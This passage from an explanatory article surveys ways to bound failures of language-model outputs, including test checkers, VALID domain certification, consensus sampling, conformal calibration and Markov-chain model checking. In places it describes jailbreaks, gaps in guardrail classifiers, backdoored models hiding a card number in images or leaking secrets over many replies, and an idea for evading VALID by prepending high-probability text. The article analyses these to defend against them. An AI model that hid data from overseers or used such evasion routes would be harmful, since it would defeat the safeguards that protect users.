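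A second, different check, such as a comparison with an older program that does the same job, can lower f further. If it catches 90% of the wrong programs that passed the tests, f falls to a tenth of its previous value. Tests written by the same model as the code may repeat the code's mistake, as model-written specifications can, and a second set of tests by that model may repeat it again. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people and left model-written tests as an open question.

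Extra checks also reject some correct code, which hurts most when few attempts are available. In Iyengar's data on a model that fixes bugs in real software, a single attempt without a check fixed 32.5% of the bugs. When a model judge had to approve the fix, the figure fell to 25.1%. SPLIT chose no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one from four attempts on. Those choices again assume that a wrong fix is no worse than no fix.

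A smaller K limits how often the loop returns wrong code on tasks the model cannot solve. The chance of returning wrong code is at most K times f, so with f = 0.02 and five attempts it is at most 10%. But for any single input, a smaller K does not change the share of returned code that is correct, and the loop solves fewer tasks. At p = 0.05, five attempts return correct code 22% of the time, compared with 72% for a hundred.

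The developer can also abstain before the attempts run out, by refusing to return code for kinds of task where the correct share is below the break-even point and sending those tasks to a person or a stronger model. This removes the worst cases but not the wrong code that passes on easier tasks. In the Llama example, a sixth of the code accepted at the first attempt is wrong. The developer also needs to know which tasks are hard. Test results alone don't show this, because an impossible task with weak tests can produce a passing program as quickly as a task the model can solve.

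## Limits that hold for every prompt: accepting outputs by comparing models

A company that runs a health chatbot doesn't want it to explain how to commit tax fraud. But the general model behind the chatbot can do so, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. One defence is a guardrail classifier, a model trained to recognise forbidden text, but it can make false acceptances, just as a test suite can. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, then checked whole regions around the classifiers' internal representations of known harmful prompts. With box-shaped regions, every check found a gap in the classifier's coverage, even though the classifiers had seemed to do well in ordinary tests.

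A sampling loop can limit what hostile prompts achieve even if no program can recognise forbidden text. The loop compares a text's probability under the main model with its probability under a second model that is unlikely to write anything forbidden, and rejects the text if the main model's probability is much higher. If a hostile prompt makes the main model very likely to write a forbidden text, the loop rejects that text every time. If the probability is low enough to pass the check, the main model hardly ever writes the text.

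### The copyright method

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used this idea to keep a model from copying works in its training data. They call a model near access-free if, for any prompt and any protected work, it is at most 2^b times as likely to produce any given text as a model trained without that work. A smaller b makes the requirement stricter.

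To build such a model, the developer splits the training data in half and trains one model on each half. If every protected work appears in only one half, one of the two models was trained without it. The combined model assigns each text the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all texts sum to one.

Suppose each model copies one work from its own half 50% of the time and otherwise writes ordinary text, with the same distribution for both. Neither model ever writes the other's work, so for each work, the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero. The combined model therefore writes only ordinary text, and any text is at most twice as likely as under either original model.

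Computing the lower probability for every possible text is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues also give a rejection loop. It samples from a model p trained on all the data and accepts a text y if p(y | x) is at most 2^b · q(y | x) for both half-data models q. The loop has no limit on attempts. If ν is the acceptance rate for prompt x, it returns an accepted text with probability p(y | x)/ν, which is at most

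(2^b / ν) · q(y | x)

The bound gets weaker as the acceptance rate ν falls. If a prompt makes the main model write acceptable text only once in a million attempts, the bound is a million times looser than if every attempt passed, because the loop keeps sampling until something passes. Limiting the loop to K attempts replaces the factor 1/ν with K, which the user can't influence, so the loop returns y with probability at most K · p(y | x).

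In one experiment, Vyas and colleagues added copies of two images to an image generator's training data until the copies made up about 2% of it. A model trained on all the data reproduced both images. The loop rejected 3.5% of that model's outputs, and none of 2,000 images it returned was a copy. The threshold b was 500 bits, so the loop could be up to about 2^500 times as likely to return an image as a model trained without that image. Vyas and colleagues estimate that such a model would produce one particular image with a probability of about 2^(−7680), so the bound for an exact copy would still be below 2^(−7000). The bound doesn't cover near copies, which are far more numerous.

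The guarantee can hold even when the model copies a protected work. If the prompt is "print the following text" followed by the work, even a model that was not trained on the work will print it. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable, since nobody blames a word processor when a user pastes protected text into it.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can also reproduce training data word for word for users who don't already have it. A user can send a fixed series of prompts, each revealing a few more bits of the data. With some training methods, a single prompt is enough, even if it contains only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

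Rescaling can cause such a failure. Suppose that, given a description of a poem's ideas, one model always writes the poem and the other writes it one time in a trillion. The poem is then the only text that both can produce, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. A loop that sampled from the first model and stopped after K attempts would return the poem with probability at most K in a trillion and otherwise abstain. Cohen adds that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

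### VALID: a guide model that never receives the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, adapted the copyright loop to keep a chatbot on its subject. Their method, VALID, limits the number of attempts and compares the general model with a small guide model trained only on texts from the permitted domain. It works as follows:

1. The general model L writes a text y of N tokens in response to the prompt x.
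2. The guide model computes G(y), the probability that it would write y. It receives only y, not the prompt.
3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(cN) · G(y), where c is a threshold that the developer chooses, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise the general model tries again. After K rejections, the system abstains.

The guide, a model trained only on the permitted domain, would be a poor chatbot by itself. On a toy task of sorting characters, such a model completed 60% to 67% of the sequences correctly, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model. But the guide only has to give permitted texts higher probabilities than forbidden ones.

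The threshold depends on N because the ratio between the two models' probabilities grows with the length of the text. Suppose the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens of permitted texts and 0.01 to tokens of forbidden ones. A permitted text of ten tokens is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely under the general model as under the guide, while for a forbidden text of two tokens the ratio is 10^2, or 100. Any fixed limit on the ratio that accepts the permitted text therefore also accepts the forbidden one. A limit of 4 per token, which corresponds to c = 2, accepts the permitted text and rejects the forbidden one.

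The guarantee is that, for every prompt x, the system returns a given text y with probability at most

2^(cN) · K · G(y)

The proof has two cases for any prompt x and any text y. If L(y | x) is above 2^(cN) · G(y), the check always rejects y, so the system never returns it. Otherwise, the general model writes y on any one attempt with probability at most 2^(cN) · G(y). The system can return y only on an attempt where the model writes it, so adding this probability over the K attempts gives the bound. The prompt does not appear in the bound because the guide never receives it.

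The proof requires the system to sample y with probability L(y | x). If a developer samples at a low temperature but computes the ratio with probabilities from temperature 1, the guarantee no longer holds.

With c = 2, one attempt and the token probabilities above, a particular forbidden text of 20 tokens has a bound of (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^(−28). The general model would write this text on the original prompt with probability 10^(−20), which exceeds the bound, so the text is rejected. To get it accepted, an attacker would have to find a prompt that makes the text a hundred million times less likely, and the model would still have to write it. This is the opposite of a usual jailbreak, which tries to make a forbidden text more likely. A permitted text of the same length has a bound of about 10^(−14), well above 10^(−20), so it passes.

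### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. For each, they trained a guide from scratch and collected texts from outside the domain as examples of forbidden output.

| Permitted domain | General model | Guide model | Examples of forbidden text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million parameters | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other subjects |
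| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters | Answers to non-medical questions |

When the threshold was set so that the check rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the forbidden test texts in all three domains had a bound below 10^(−10). In the medical domain, the bound for a typical forbidden text was about 10^24 times lower than the probability that the general model gave the text on an ordinary prompt. This comparison matters because any particular long text is improbable, even without a safeguard.

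A limit that covers every forbidden text in the test set is harder to achieve because it depends on the text with the highest bound. In the medical test, with one attempt per question, getting the bound for every forbidden text below 10^(−5) meant rejecting 15% of the permitted texts.

To measure the loss of useful answers, Emde and colleagues used PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. They counted a question as answered correctly only if the general model chose the right short answer and the check accepted the benchmark's own long answer.

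| Limit for every forbidden test text | PubMedQA score |
| --- | --- |
| No check | 73.4% |
| 10^(−5) | 66.7% |
| 10^(−10) | 47.7% |

Because the check ran on reference answers, these scores don't directly show how often a user would get a correct answer from the loop.

The guide had been trained on PubMedQA's training questions, which probably helped. On medical questions from MMLU, a broader exam benchmark, the score was 37.1% with the limit set to 1. That limit restricts nothing, since no probability exceeds 1, but the check still rejected many answers. With a limit of 10^(−10), the score was 14.1%. Emde and colleagues found that the guide assigned some MMLU answers probabilities as low as those of forbidden texts, and they expect that training it on similar questions would help. A developer should therefore test the guide on the questions users ask.

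### What extra attempts cost

Each extra attempt with VALID loosens the bound, because the general model has another chance to write a forbidden text that passes the check. The bound for ten attempts is ten times as high as the bound for one. Extra attempts never weaken the validity guarantee when the checker is sound.

This may matter little when the bound is 10^(−10), and extra attempts reduce abstention. In the medical test, for thresholds above 2, five attempts roughly halved the share of permitted questions that went unanswered. The gain was probably limited because the failures, as with the JSON schemas, were concentrated on certain inputs, perhaps questions on subjects that the guide handles poorly.

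A developer can also lower c by log₂(K)/N to keep the bound unchanged for a text of N tokens. For five attempts and 20 tokens, this reduces c by only 0.12. The reduction is larger for shorter texts, so the shortest forbidden text that matters determines how far to lower c.

The bound applies to one request, but an attacker can send many. A limit of 10^(−5) per request gives no useful guarantee over a million requests. A company that relies on the bound therefore needs to restrict how many requests each user can make.

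### What the VALID certificate leaves open

VALID limits the probability of each forbidden text separately. Many different texts could give an attacker the same advice on tax fraud, perhaps more than anyone could list. Even if each text has a tiny probability, the probability of getting one of them may be high.

Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response per year, and they recommend a limit of about 10^(−9). This is roughly right if only one text is forbidden. If 10,000 texts were forbidden, each with a bound of 10^(−9), the certificate would allow a total probability of 10^(−5) per request, or about one forbidden response every three hours.

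In principle, adding up the bounds also limits the total probability. For forbidden texts of N tokens, the total is at most

2^(cN) · K · (the probability that the guide writes any forbidden text of N tokens)

The factor 2^(cN) makes the limit hard to use. The threshold c that best separated the medical test texts was 5.35, which gives a factor of about 10^32 for 20 tokens. The limit would be informative only if the guide wrote forbidden texts of that length less than once in 10^32 samples, and no one could confirm a rate that low by sampling. Emde and colleagues also call the total intractable, because the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with their length and the set is hard to describe precisely.

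Emde and colleagues therefore check a finite set of examples. The bound for any given text is a formal guarantee, and a developer can calculate it exactly. But a forbidden text outside the test set may have a much higher bound than any text in it. For example, an attacker could ask the model to repeat a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability and then explain how to build a bomb. Emde and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities and the guide has learned nothing about bombs.

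*C-SafeGen* (2026) instead uses test data to infer a high-confidence upper bound on the total probability of unsafe output. Unlike limits that hold for every prompt, such a bound normally covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test data, not those an attacker invents.

VALID's check also accepted more off-topic text when the general model wrote the responses itself. At the threshold that rejects 10% of permitted texts, the bound for a tenth of the model's off-topic medical responses was at least 10^8 times higher than the probability the model had assigned them, so the check would have accepted all of that tenth. For the median response, the bound was about 10^33 times lower than the model's probability, so the median alone doesn't show that the check accepts some off-topic responses.

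Hiding the prompt from the guide protects the guide against attacks but also removes context. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that is asked "How often should I shower?" The answer "Once a year" is bad advice, but the guide may accept it because it would be a good answer to a question about tax returns. They suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question, so that the answer contains the word "shower" and the guide can reject it.

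Harmful answers within the permitted domain are a more serious problem. A small guide may assign almost the same probability to "take two tablets" as to "take twenty tablets", since both look like medical text. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID can probably stop a model from producing text on other subjects but cannot align it (make it behave as intended). They mention a supermarket's meal planner that returned toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. VALID would have helped only if the guide had assigned the ingredients a low probability, because a meal planner is supposed to produce recipes.

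### Consensus sampling

A model can hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that provably can't be detected by examining the output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the output probabilities of n models, some of which may be malicious. The developer assumes that at least s of them are safe but doesn't need to know which ones.

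On each attempt, the algorithm picks a model at random and samples a text y from it. It then computes the probability of y under all n models and accepts y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities)

After K rejections, it abstains.

Suppose at least two of three models are safe. If the three models give a text probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the two lowest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the algorithm accepts the text 75% of the time. If a malicious model instead gives a flawed program a probability of 0.3, while each of the others gives it one in a billion, the algorithm accepts the program about once in a hundred million times.

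The probability of returning an unsafe output within K attempts is at most K times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its total probability of producing an unsafe output for the given prompt. On each attempt, the algorithm samples an output y with probability equal to the average of all n models' probabilities of producing y. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s lowest of those n probabilities, which is at most the average over the s safest models. Adding up these probabilities for all unsafe outputs gives at most the safest models' average risk for one attempt, and at most K times that for K attempts.

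This limits the total probability of unsafe outputs, which VALID does not usefully do. It also works for any definition of "unsafe", because the algorithm does not use one. If the two safe models each produce unsafe output once in a million samples, a loop of ten attempts produces it at most once in 100,000 runs, whatever the third model does.

Consensus sampling needs a stronger assumption about the prompt than VALID does. VALID's guide never receives the prompt, so no prompt can raise its probabilities. In consensus sampling, all the models receive it, so the guarantee depends on how the safe models behave on that prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once. If a jailbreak makes all three models write a harmful answer half the time, the bound allows the loop to output one half the time too. The method is better suited to backdoors, which are hidden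 triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, because the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s of the models.

The safe models' outputs must also overlap enough for the loop to return an answer. Their overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each text. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if there is no text that all of them can produce. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the chance of abstention after K attempts is at most 0.9^K. Ten attempts could therefore leave 35% of requests unanswered. To guarantee an answer 99% of the time, the developer needs 44 attempts, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on this trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

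In practice, the overlap between language models may be far below 0.2. Two good models can write equally accurate summaries in different words, and each may give the other's wording almost no probability. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially as texts get longer, so the method is more promising for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer texts, they suggest, but have not tested, a variant in which several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, whose outputs would then be more alike.

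The image experiment avoided the problem of low overlap. For each of 30 prompts, two safe sources sampled from the same image model, while a third hid a made-up card number in its image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one.

| Attempts allowed | Abstained | Returned a hidden number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
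| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

With 30 prompts, a true failure rate of up to 12% would be compatible with these results. In this set-up, the formula predicts that the loop would abstain 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of the time, which also fits the results. The third source was easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, not as a test against optimised attacks.

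As with VALID, the limit applies to each request, so the risk accumulates across requests. Kalai and colleagues show that the loop behaves as if it drew K outputs from the safe models and the malicious models could influence only which one it returned, if any. There are K + 1 possible results, so one reply can reveal at most log₂(K + 1) bits of a secret. With 15 attempts, the maximum is 4 bits. A 20-digit card number contains about 67 bits, so a malicious model would need at least 17 replies to leak all of it.

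## Measuring and calibrating a failure rate

Many developers have neither a sound checker nor a second model whose probabilities could limit the outputs for every prompt. They can still run the system many times, count failures, and infer a bound on the failure rate, which is called a statistical guarantee. A failure can be an abstention or an invalid output that the checker accepted, depending on which rate the developer wants to bound.

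### A test with no failures

Suppose a system fails on a fraction r of requests. A test of n independent requests then shows no failure with probability (1 − r)^n. The upper bound after such a test is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, where the 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

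*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the test would still find no harmful answers 59% of the time. The paper's largest test set has 2,100 prompts, which would lower the bound only to 0.14%.

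| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Average failures in a billion calls at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

A claim that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one trial fails. Someone also has to judge every output. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the bound on the true rate doubles.

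The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate is one in a million or higher, at least 95% of tests with three million trials will reveal a failure. This no longer holds if the developer patches only the prompt that failed and repeats the test until it finds no failures. Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000 and the patches don't change it. Each test of 2,995 requests has a 5% chance of finding no failures, so the chance that at least one of 14 such tests finds none is 51%.

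Running the same 100 prompts 30,000 times each does not count as three million trials either, because acceptance rates differ between prompts. If the system always fails on 1% of prompts, a set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, however many times the developer runs each prompt.

When a test finds failures, the developer may want to know how likely other kinds are. A standard estimate uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 3,000 sessions reveal 12 such kinds, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 12/3,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same count in an upper bound that stays valid throughout testing, so the tester can check it after every session and stop at any time.

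### When the bound lapses

These bounds apply only to the system and the mix of requests in the test. Suppose a system fails on half of the requests in Icelandic and no others, and 0.02% of requests are in Icelandic. The failure rate is then 0.01%, and a test of 3,000 requests will probably show no failures. If the system launches in Iceland and the share of requests in Icelandic rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to 10%.

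A developer can extend the bound to a new mix of requests only by limiting how much the mix can change. If no kind of request becomes more than ten times as common as in the test, the failure rate rises at most tenfold. In the example, Icelandic requests became a thousand times as common. An attacker changes the mix even more by sending only requests that fail, so an average over ordinary users gives no protection. Limits from comparing models hold for every prompt, so they don't depend on the mix.

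Changing the model, system prompt, temperature or number of attempts also creates a different system with its own failure rate. The old test does not bound that rate, even if the change looks like an improvement.

### Conformal Language Modeling

Labelled data can also be used to tune a loop so that it meets a chosen failure rate. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, did this for tasks without a sound checker, such as writing reports on X-rays. Their loop returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. For each prompt, it works as follows:

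1. The model writes a candidate.
2. The loop discards the candidate if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂, or if its similarity to a candidate already in the set is above λ₁.
3. Otherwise the loop adds the candidate to the set and computes a confidence score for the whole set. If this score is at least λ₃, the loop returns the set.
4. If not, the model writes another candidate, up to a fixed maximum number of samples.

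The quality score is the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length. The similarity score measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The confidence score can be, for example, the sum of the quality scores in the set. The guarantee holds even if these scores are inaccurate, because the thresholds come from data.

To choose thresholds, the developer needs prompts for which someone can say whether an answer is acceptable. The developer runs the loop on n of these prompts and counts the failures, which are sets without an acceptable answer. The developer then calculates the binomial probability of getting that many failures or fewer if each prompt failed with probability ε, the tolerated rate. The thresholds pass if this probability is at most δ, because a true failure rate above ε would make such a low count even less likely. With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05,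 they pass with up to four failures. With no failures, this is the same calculation as the rule of three.

If many combinations of thresholds were tested, some bad ones would pass by luck. To limit this risk, Quach and colleagues use part of the data to rank the combinations from most to least promising. They then test the combinations in that order on the rest of the data and stop at the first failure. A bad combination can pass only if the first bad one in the order does, which happens with probability at most δ. Among the combinations that pass, they choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none passes, the method gives no thresholds.

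The exact guarantee is

P( P(the set for a new prompt contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new prompts, and the outer one is over the labelled data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibrations produce a loop whose sets contain an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new prompts. The user still has to find the acceptable answer in the set.

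The proof assumes that calibration prompts and new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover conversations, where each prompt depends on the last, or changes in the mix of prompts. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. A loop with ε = 0.1 can meet it while failing on every X-ray of a rare disease, if these make up less than a tenth of the total. Quach and colleagues say that the guarantee need not hold for a particular type of input.

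### What the experiments measured

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with at most 20 samples per prompt and δ = 0.05.

| Task | Model | An answer counted as acceptable if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | An automatic labeller found the same 14 labels as in a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, 3 billion parameters | Its word overlap with a human summary was high enough |
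| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | It matched a reference answer exactly |

Each experiment used 100 random splits of the data, with 30% for calibration and 70% for measuring the result. For trivia, this was about 4,400 questions for calibration and 10,300 for measurement. In all three tasks, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. However, δ limits how often calibration misses the target, and the average does not show how many of the 100 calibrations did. On trivia, using the quality scores to decide when to stop produced sets that were, averaged over the targets, less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples.

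The results depend heavily on how "acceptable" is defined. For one X-ray, the loop stopped at the third report, which the labeller accepted although it put scarring in the right lung instead of the left. The 14 labels don't distinguish left from right, so a system that always confused the two sides could still satisfy the guarantee. For one news article, the loop drew 19 summaries and kept eight. Only the nineteenth counted as acceptable, although the first reported the same facts in slightly different words. Such false rejections don't invalidate the guarantee, but they make the loop draw more samples than it needs.

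### Later conformal methods

The cap on samples limits how low the failure rate can go. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate this limit before choosing a threshold by counting the calibration prompts for which none of the K samples is acceptable. If there are 80 such prompts among 1,000, no rule for selecting among the samples can promise a failure rate much below 8%. Their theorem covers any target down to the number of such prompts divided by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration prompts. The threshold formula requires adding one to the number of such prompts before dividing, which raises the lowest usable target in this example from 7.99% to 8.09%.

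Users often want one answer instead of a set. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee for a single response and let the system abstain. Another language model scores each claim in a response from 0 to 1, and the product of these scores is the response's score. For example, a response with three claims scored 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 scores 0.684. The system draws several responses and discards those that score below a threshold τ. It then picks at random from the remaining responses and an abstention, which has a small fixed weight. If no response passes, it always abstains.

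Calibration sets τ so that the average loss stays below a limit α. The loss can be, for example, 1 for a response with a false claim and 0 for a correct response or an abstention. In that case, α limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, including those on which the system abstains. With α = 5%, a system that abstains on 90% of requests could be wrong in half of the answers it gives. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so there is no separate δ, and the average loss after one particular calibration may exceed α. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, Emmenegger and colleagues report more useful responses than with an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished text.

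*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) addresses the problem that the guarantee holds only on average across prompts. An exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without further assumptions, because a prompt may never have appeared in the calibration data and the model could behave differently on it. The paper's method sets a looser threshold for hard prompts than for easy ones, estimating difficulty from the scores a verifier model gives the sampled answers. If the features used to set the threshold only indicate which group a prompt belongs to, the guarantee holds within each group.

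The test used school mathematics problems, with five samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a target of 95%. Coverage here is the share of problems whose set contains a correct answer.

| Method | Coverage overall | Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups | Average set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold for all prompts | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Threshold based on difficulty | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
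| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

The new method raised coverage on the hardest problems and halved the size of the sets, though coverage for the worst group stayed below 95%. But returning only the answer the verifier scored highest did almost as well. On trivia questions with a target of 80%, the new method covered only 76.2%, while a more conservative variant reached 80.1% with larger sets. The new method probably fell short because the tested version drops some accepted answers to keep the sets small, which the theorem does not account for.

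### Unrolling a model into a Markov chain

A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the failure rate for a given prompt instead of estimating it. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, did this with a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. For each input, the software builds the chain as follows:

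1. Every unfinished text is a state, starting with the empty output.
2. Each next token with a probability of at least 0.5% leads to a new state. The software sends the remaining probability to a state called "pruned".
3. If the total probability of a path falls below one in 10,000, the software also sends it to "pruned". Paths that are still unfinished after 20 tokens go to "truncated".
4. A program called PRISM works backwards from the finished texts to calculate the probability of each outcome.

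Suppose 92% of the probability ends in valid texts, 3% in invalid ones and 5% in pruned ones. The true chance of a valid output is then between 92% and 97%, because the pruned texts may all be invalid or all be valid. The BEAVER algorithm by Wadhwa and colleagues computes the same kind of interval for one prompt. Spieker and colleagues also summarize results over many inputs by computing the share whose chance of a valid output is certain to exceed a chosen level.

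They mainly studied a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part, for example by casting it, then milling, then grinding. There are 7,840 possible parts, and the model's vocabulary has 53 tokens. Other researchers had trained eight versions on different shares of the data. A plan was correctly ordered if it started with a shaping step, followed by any machining steps and then any finishing steps.

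| Share of data used for training | Accuracy on test parts | Average probability pruned | Test parts with at least a 90% certified chance of a correctly ordered plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |

The accuracy figures come from greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the version trained on 15% of the data would leave the analysed paths 9.3% of the time on average. Nobody checked the pruned plans, so this figure is not an error rate. None of the paths that the software kept was misordered, but some of the pruned ones may be. In a sample of 50 parts, expanding the largest pruned branches for five rounds reduced the median probability of leaving the analysed paths from 9.0% to 6.7%.

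The chains also predict how well a sampling loop would work without running it. For the version trained on 1% of the data, ten samples at temperature 0.5 would include a correctly ordered plan for almost every part, but the reference plan for only 56% of parts, compared with 47% for greedy decoding. A loop that checks only the order would therefore deliver a plan almost every time, but the plan would often differ from the reference.

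### Why the method stays small

The second case was a model that writes molecules as text, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Building and checking the chain took almost nine minutes per prompt on average, against less than a second for the manufacturing model. For 110 of 200 prompts, no analysed path ended in a chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, the analysed paths led to a finished text 24.8% of the time and to a valid molecule 8.4% of the time, so about two thirds of the finished texts, weighted by probability, were invalid. Because most of the probability is unaccounted for, these figures don't show how often the model would really succeed.

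Longer texts make this much worse. Suppose a model's most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. After 100 tokens, even the most probable text has a probability of 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, which is below the cutoff of one in 10,000. The software would prune every text of that length, and the certified interval would run from 0 to 100%. A lower cutoff quickly creates too many states. Spieker and colleagues have not tested outputs much longer than 20 tokens.

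### What is random in each claim

All three methods can produce a statement such as "valid at least 90% of the time", but the probability refers to something different for each method.

| Method | What is random | What the figure limits | Claim about one particular prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test with no failures | The test requests and the outputs | The average failure rate | None |
| Conformal Language Modeling | The calibration data, then the new prompt and the outputs | The share of new prompts without an acceptable answer | None |
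| Model checking | The model's choice of tokens | The chance of an invalid output for that prompt | A certified interval |

In a test or a calibration, an unlucky sample can make the stated bound false. If 100 hospitals each calibrate their own X-ray system with δ = 0.05, up to five on average may get a system that misses its target, and those hospitals cannot tell from their calibration data. The model-checking interval has no confidence level, because the software calculates it from the model's probabilities instead of estimating it from samples. It is a formal guarantee, but only for that prompt, model and temperature. A claim about the share of all inputs still needs a representative sample, unless the developer can analyse every possible input.

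The difference matters when a developer adds retries. For the manufacturing model trained on half of the data, every test part had at least a 90% chance of a correctly ordered plan on each sample. With five independent attempts and a sound checker, all five would fail at most once in 100,000 runs for each part. If the developer knew only that 90% of samples were correctly ordered on average, the same five attempts could still all fail every time on one part in ten.

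## Sampling loops inside tasks of many steps

A failure rate that is low enough for a single request can be far too high inside a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and one error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − e)^n

If the probability e that a step fails is 1%, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. To have a 99% chance of completing a million steps, e must be no more than about 10^(−8).

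### Retrying one step at a time

If each step has a sound checker, a few retries per step are enough to reach this level. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, eight independent attempts all fail with probability 0.1^8, which is 10^(−8). Most steps need only one attempt, so a million steps take about 1.1 million attempts on average.

Checking each step and keeping accepted results reduces the number of attempts a task needs. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9. If the system tested only the final result, a run would succeed with probability 0.9^100, so the system would need about 37,600 complete runs on average, or 3.8 million steps. If it checked every step and retried only the failed ones, it would need about 111 step attempts on average.

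Retrying doesn't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers each step correctly 90% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About one in 900 accepted answers is wrong, so a task of 1,000 steps finishes without an error about 33% of the time, however many attempts each step gets. For a 99% chance of completing a million steps correctly, the checker could accept at most about one in 11 million wrong answers.

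Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds of failure in one bound. If an attempt fails the check with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of accepted answers is wrong, a task of n steps with K attempts per step succeeds with probability at least

[(1 − ρ^K)(1 − α)]^n

In their example, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each, half of all attempts fail the check, and one accepted answer in 5,000 is wrong. The bound is 95.6%. More attempts would improve only the chance that every step gets an accepted answer, so the bound could never exceed 98%.

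### Voting instead of checking: MAKER

Many steps have no sound checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used votes instead in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

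Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. For every move, the system works as follows:

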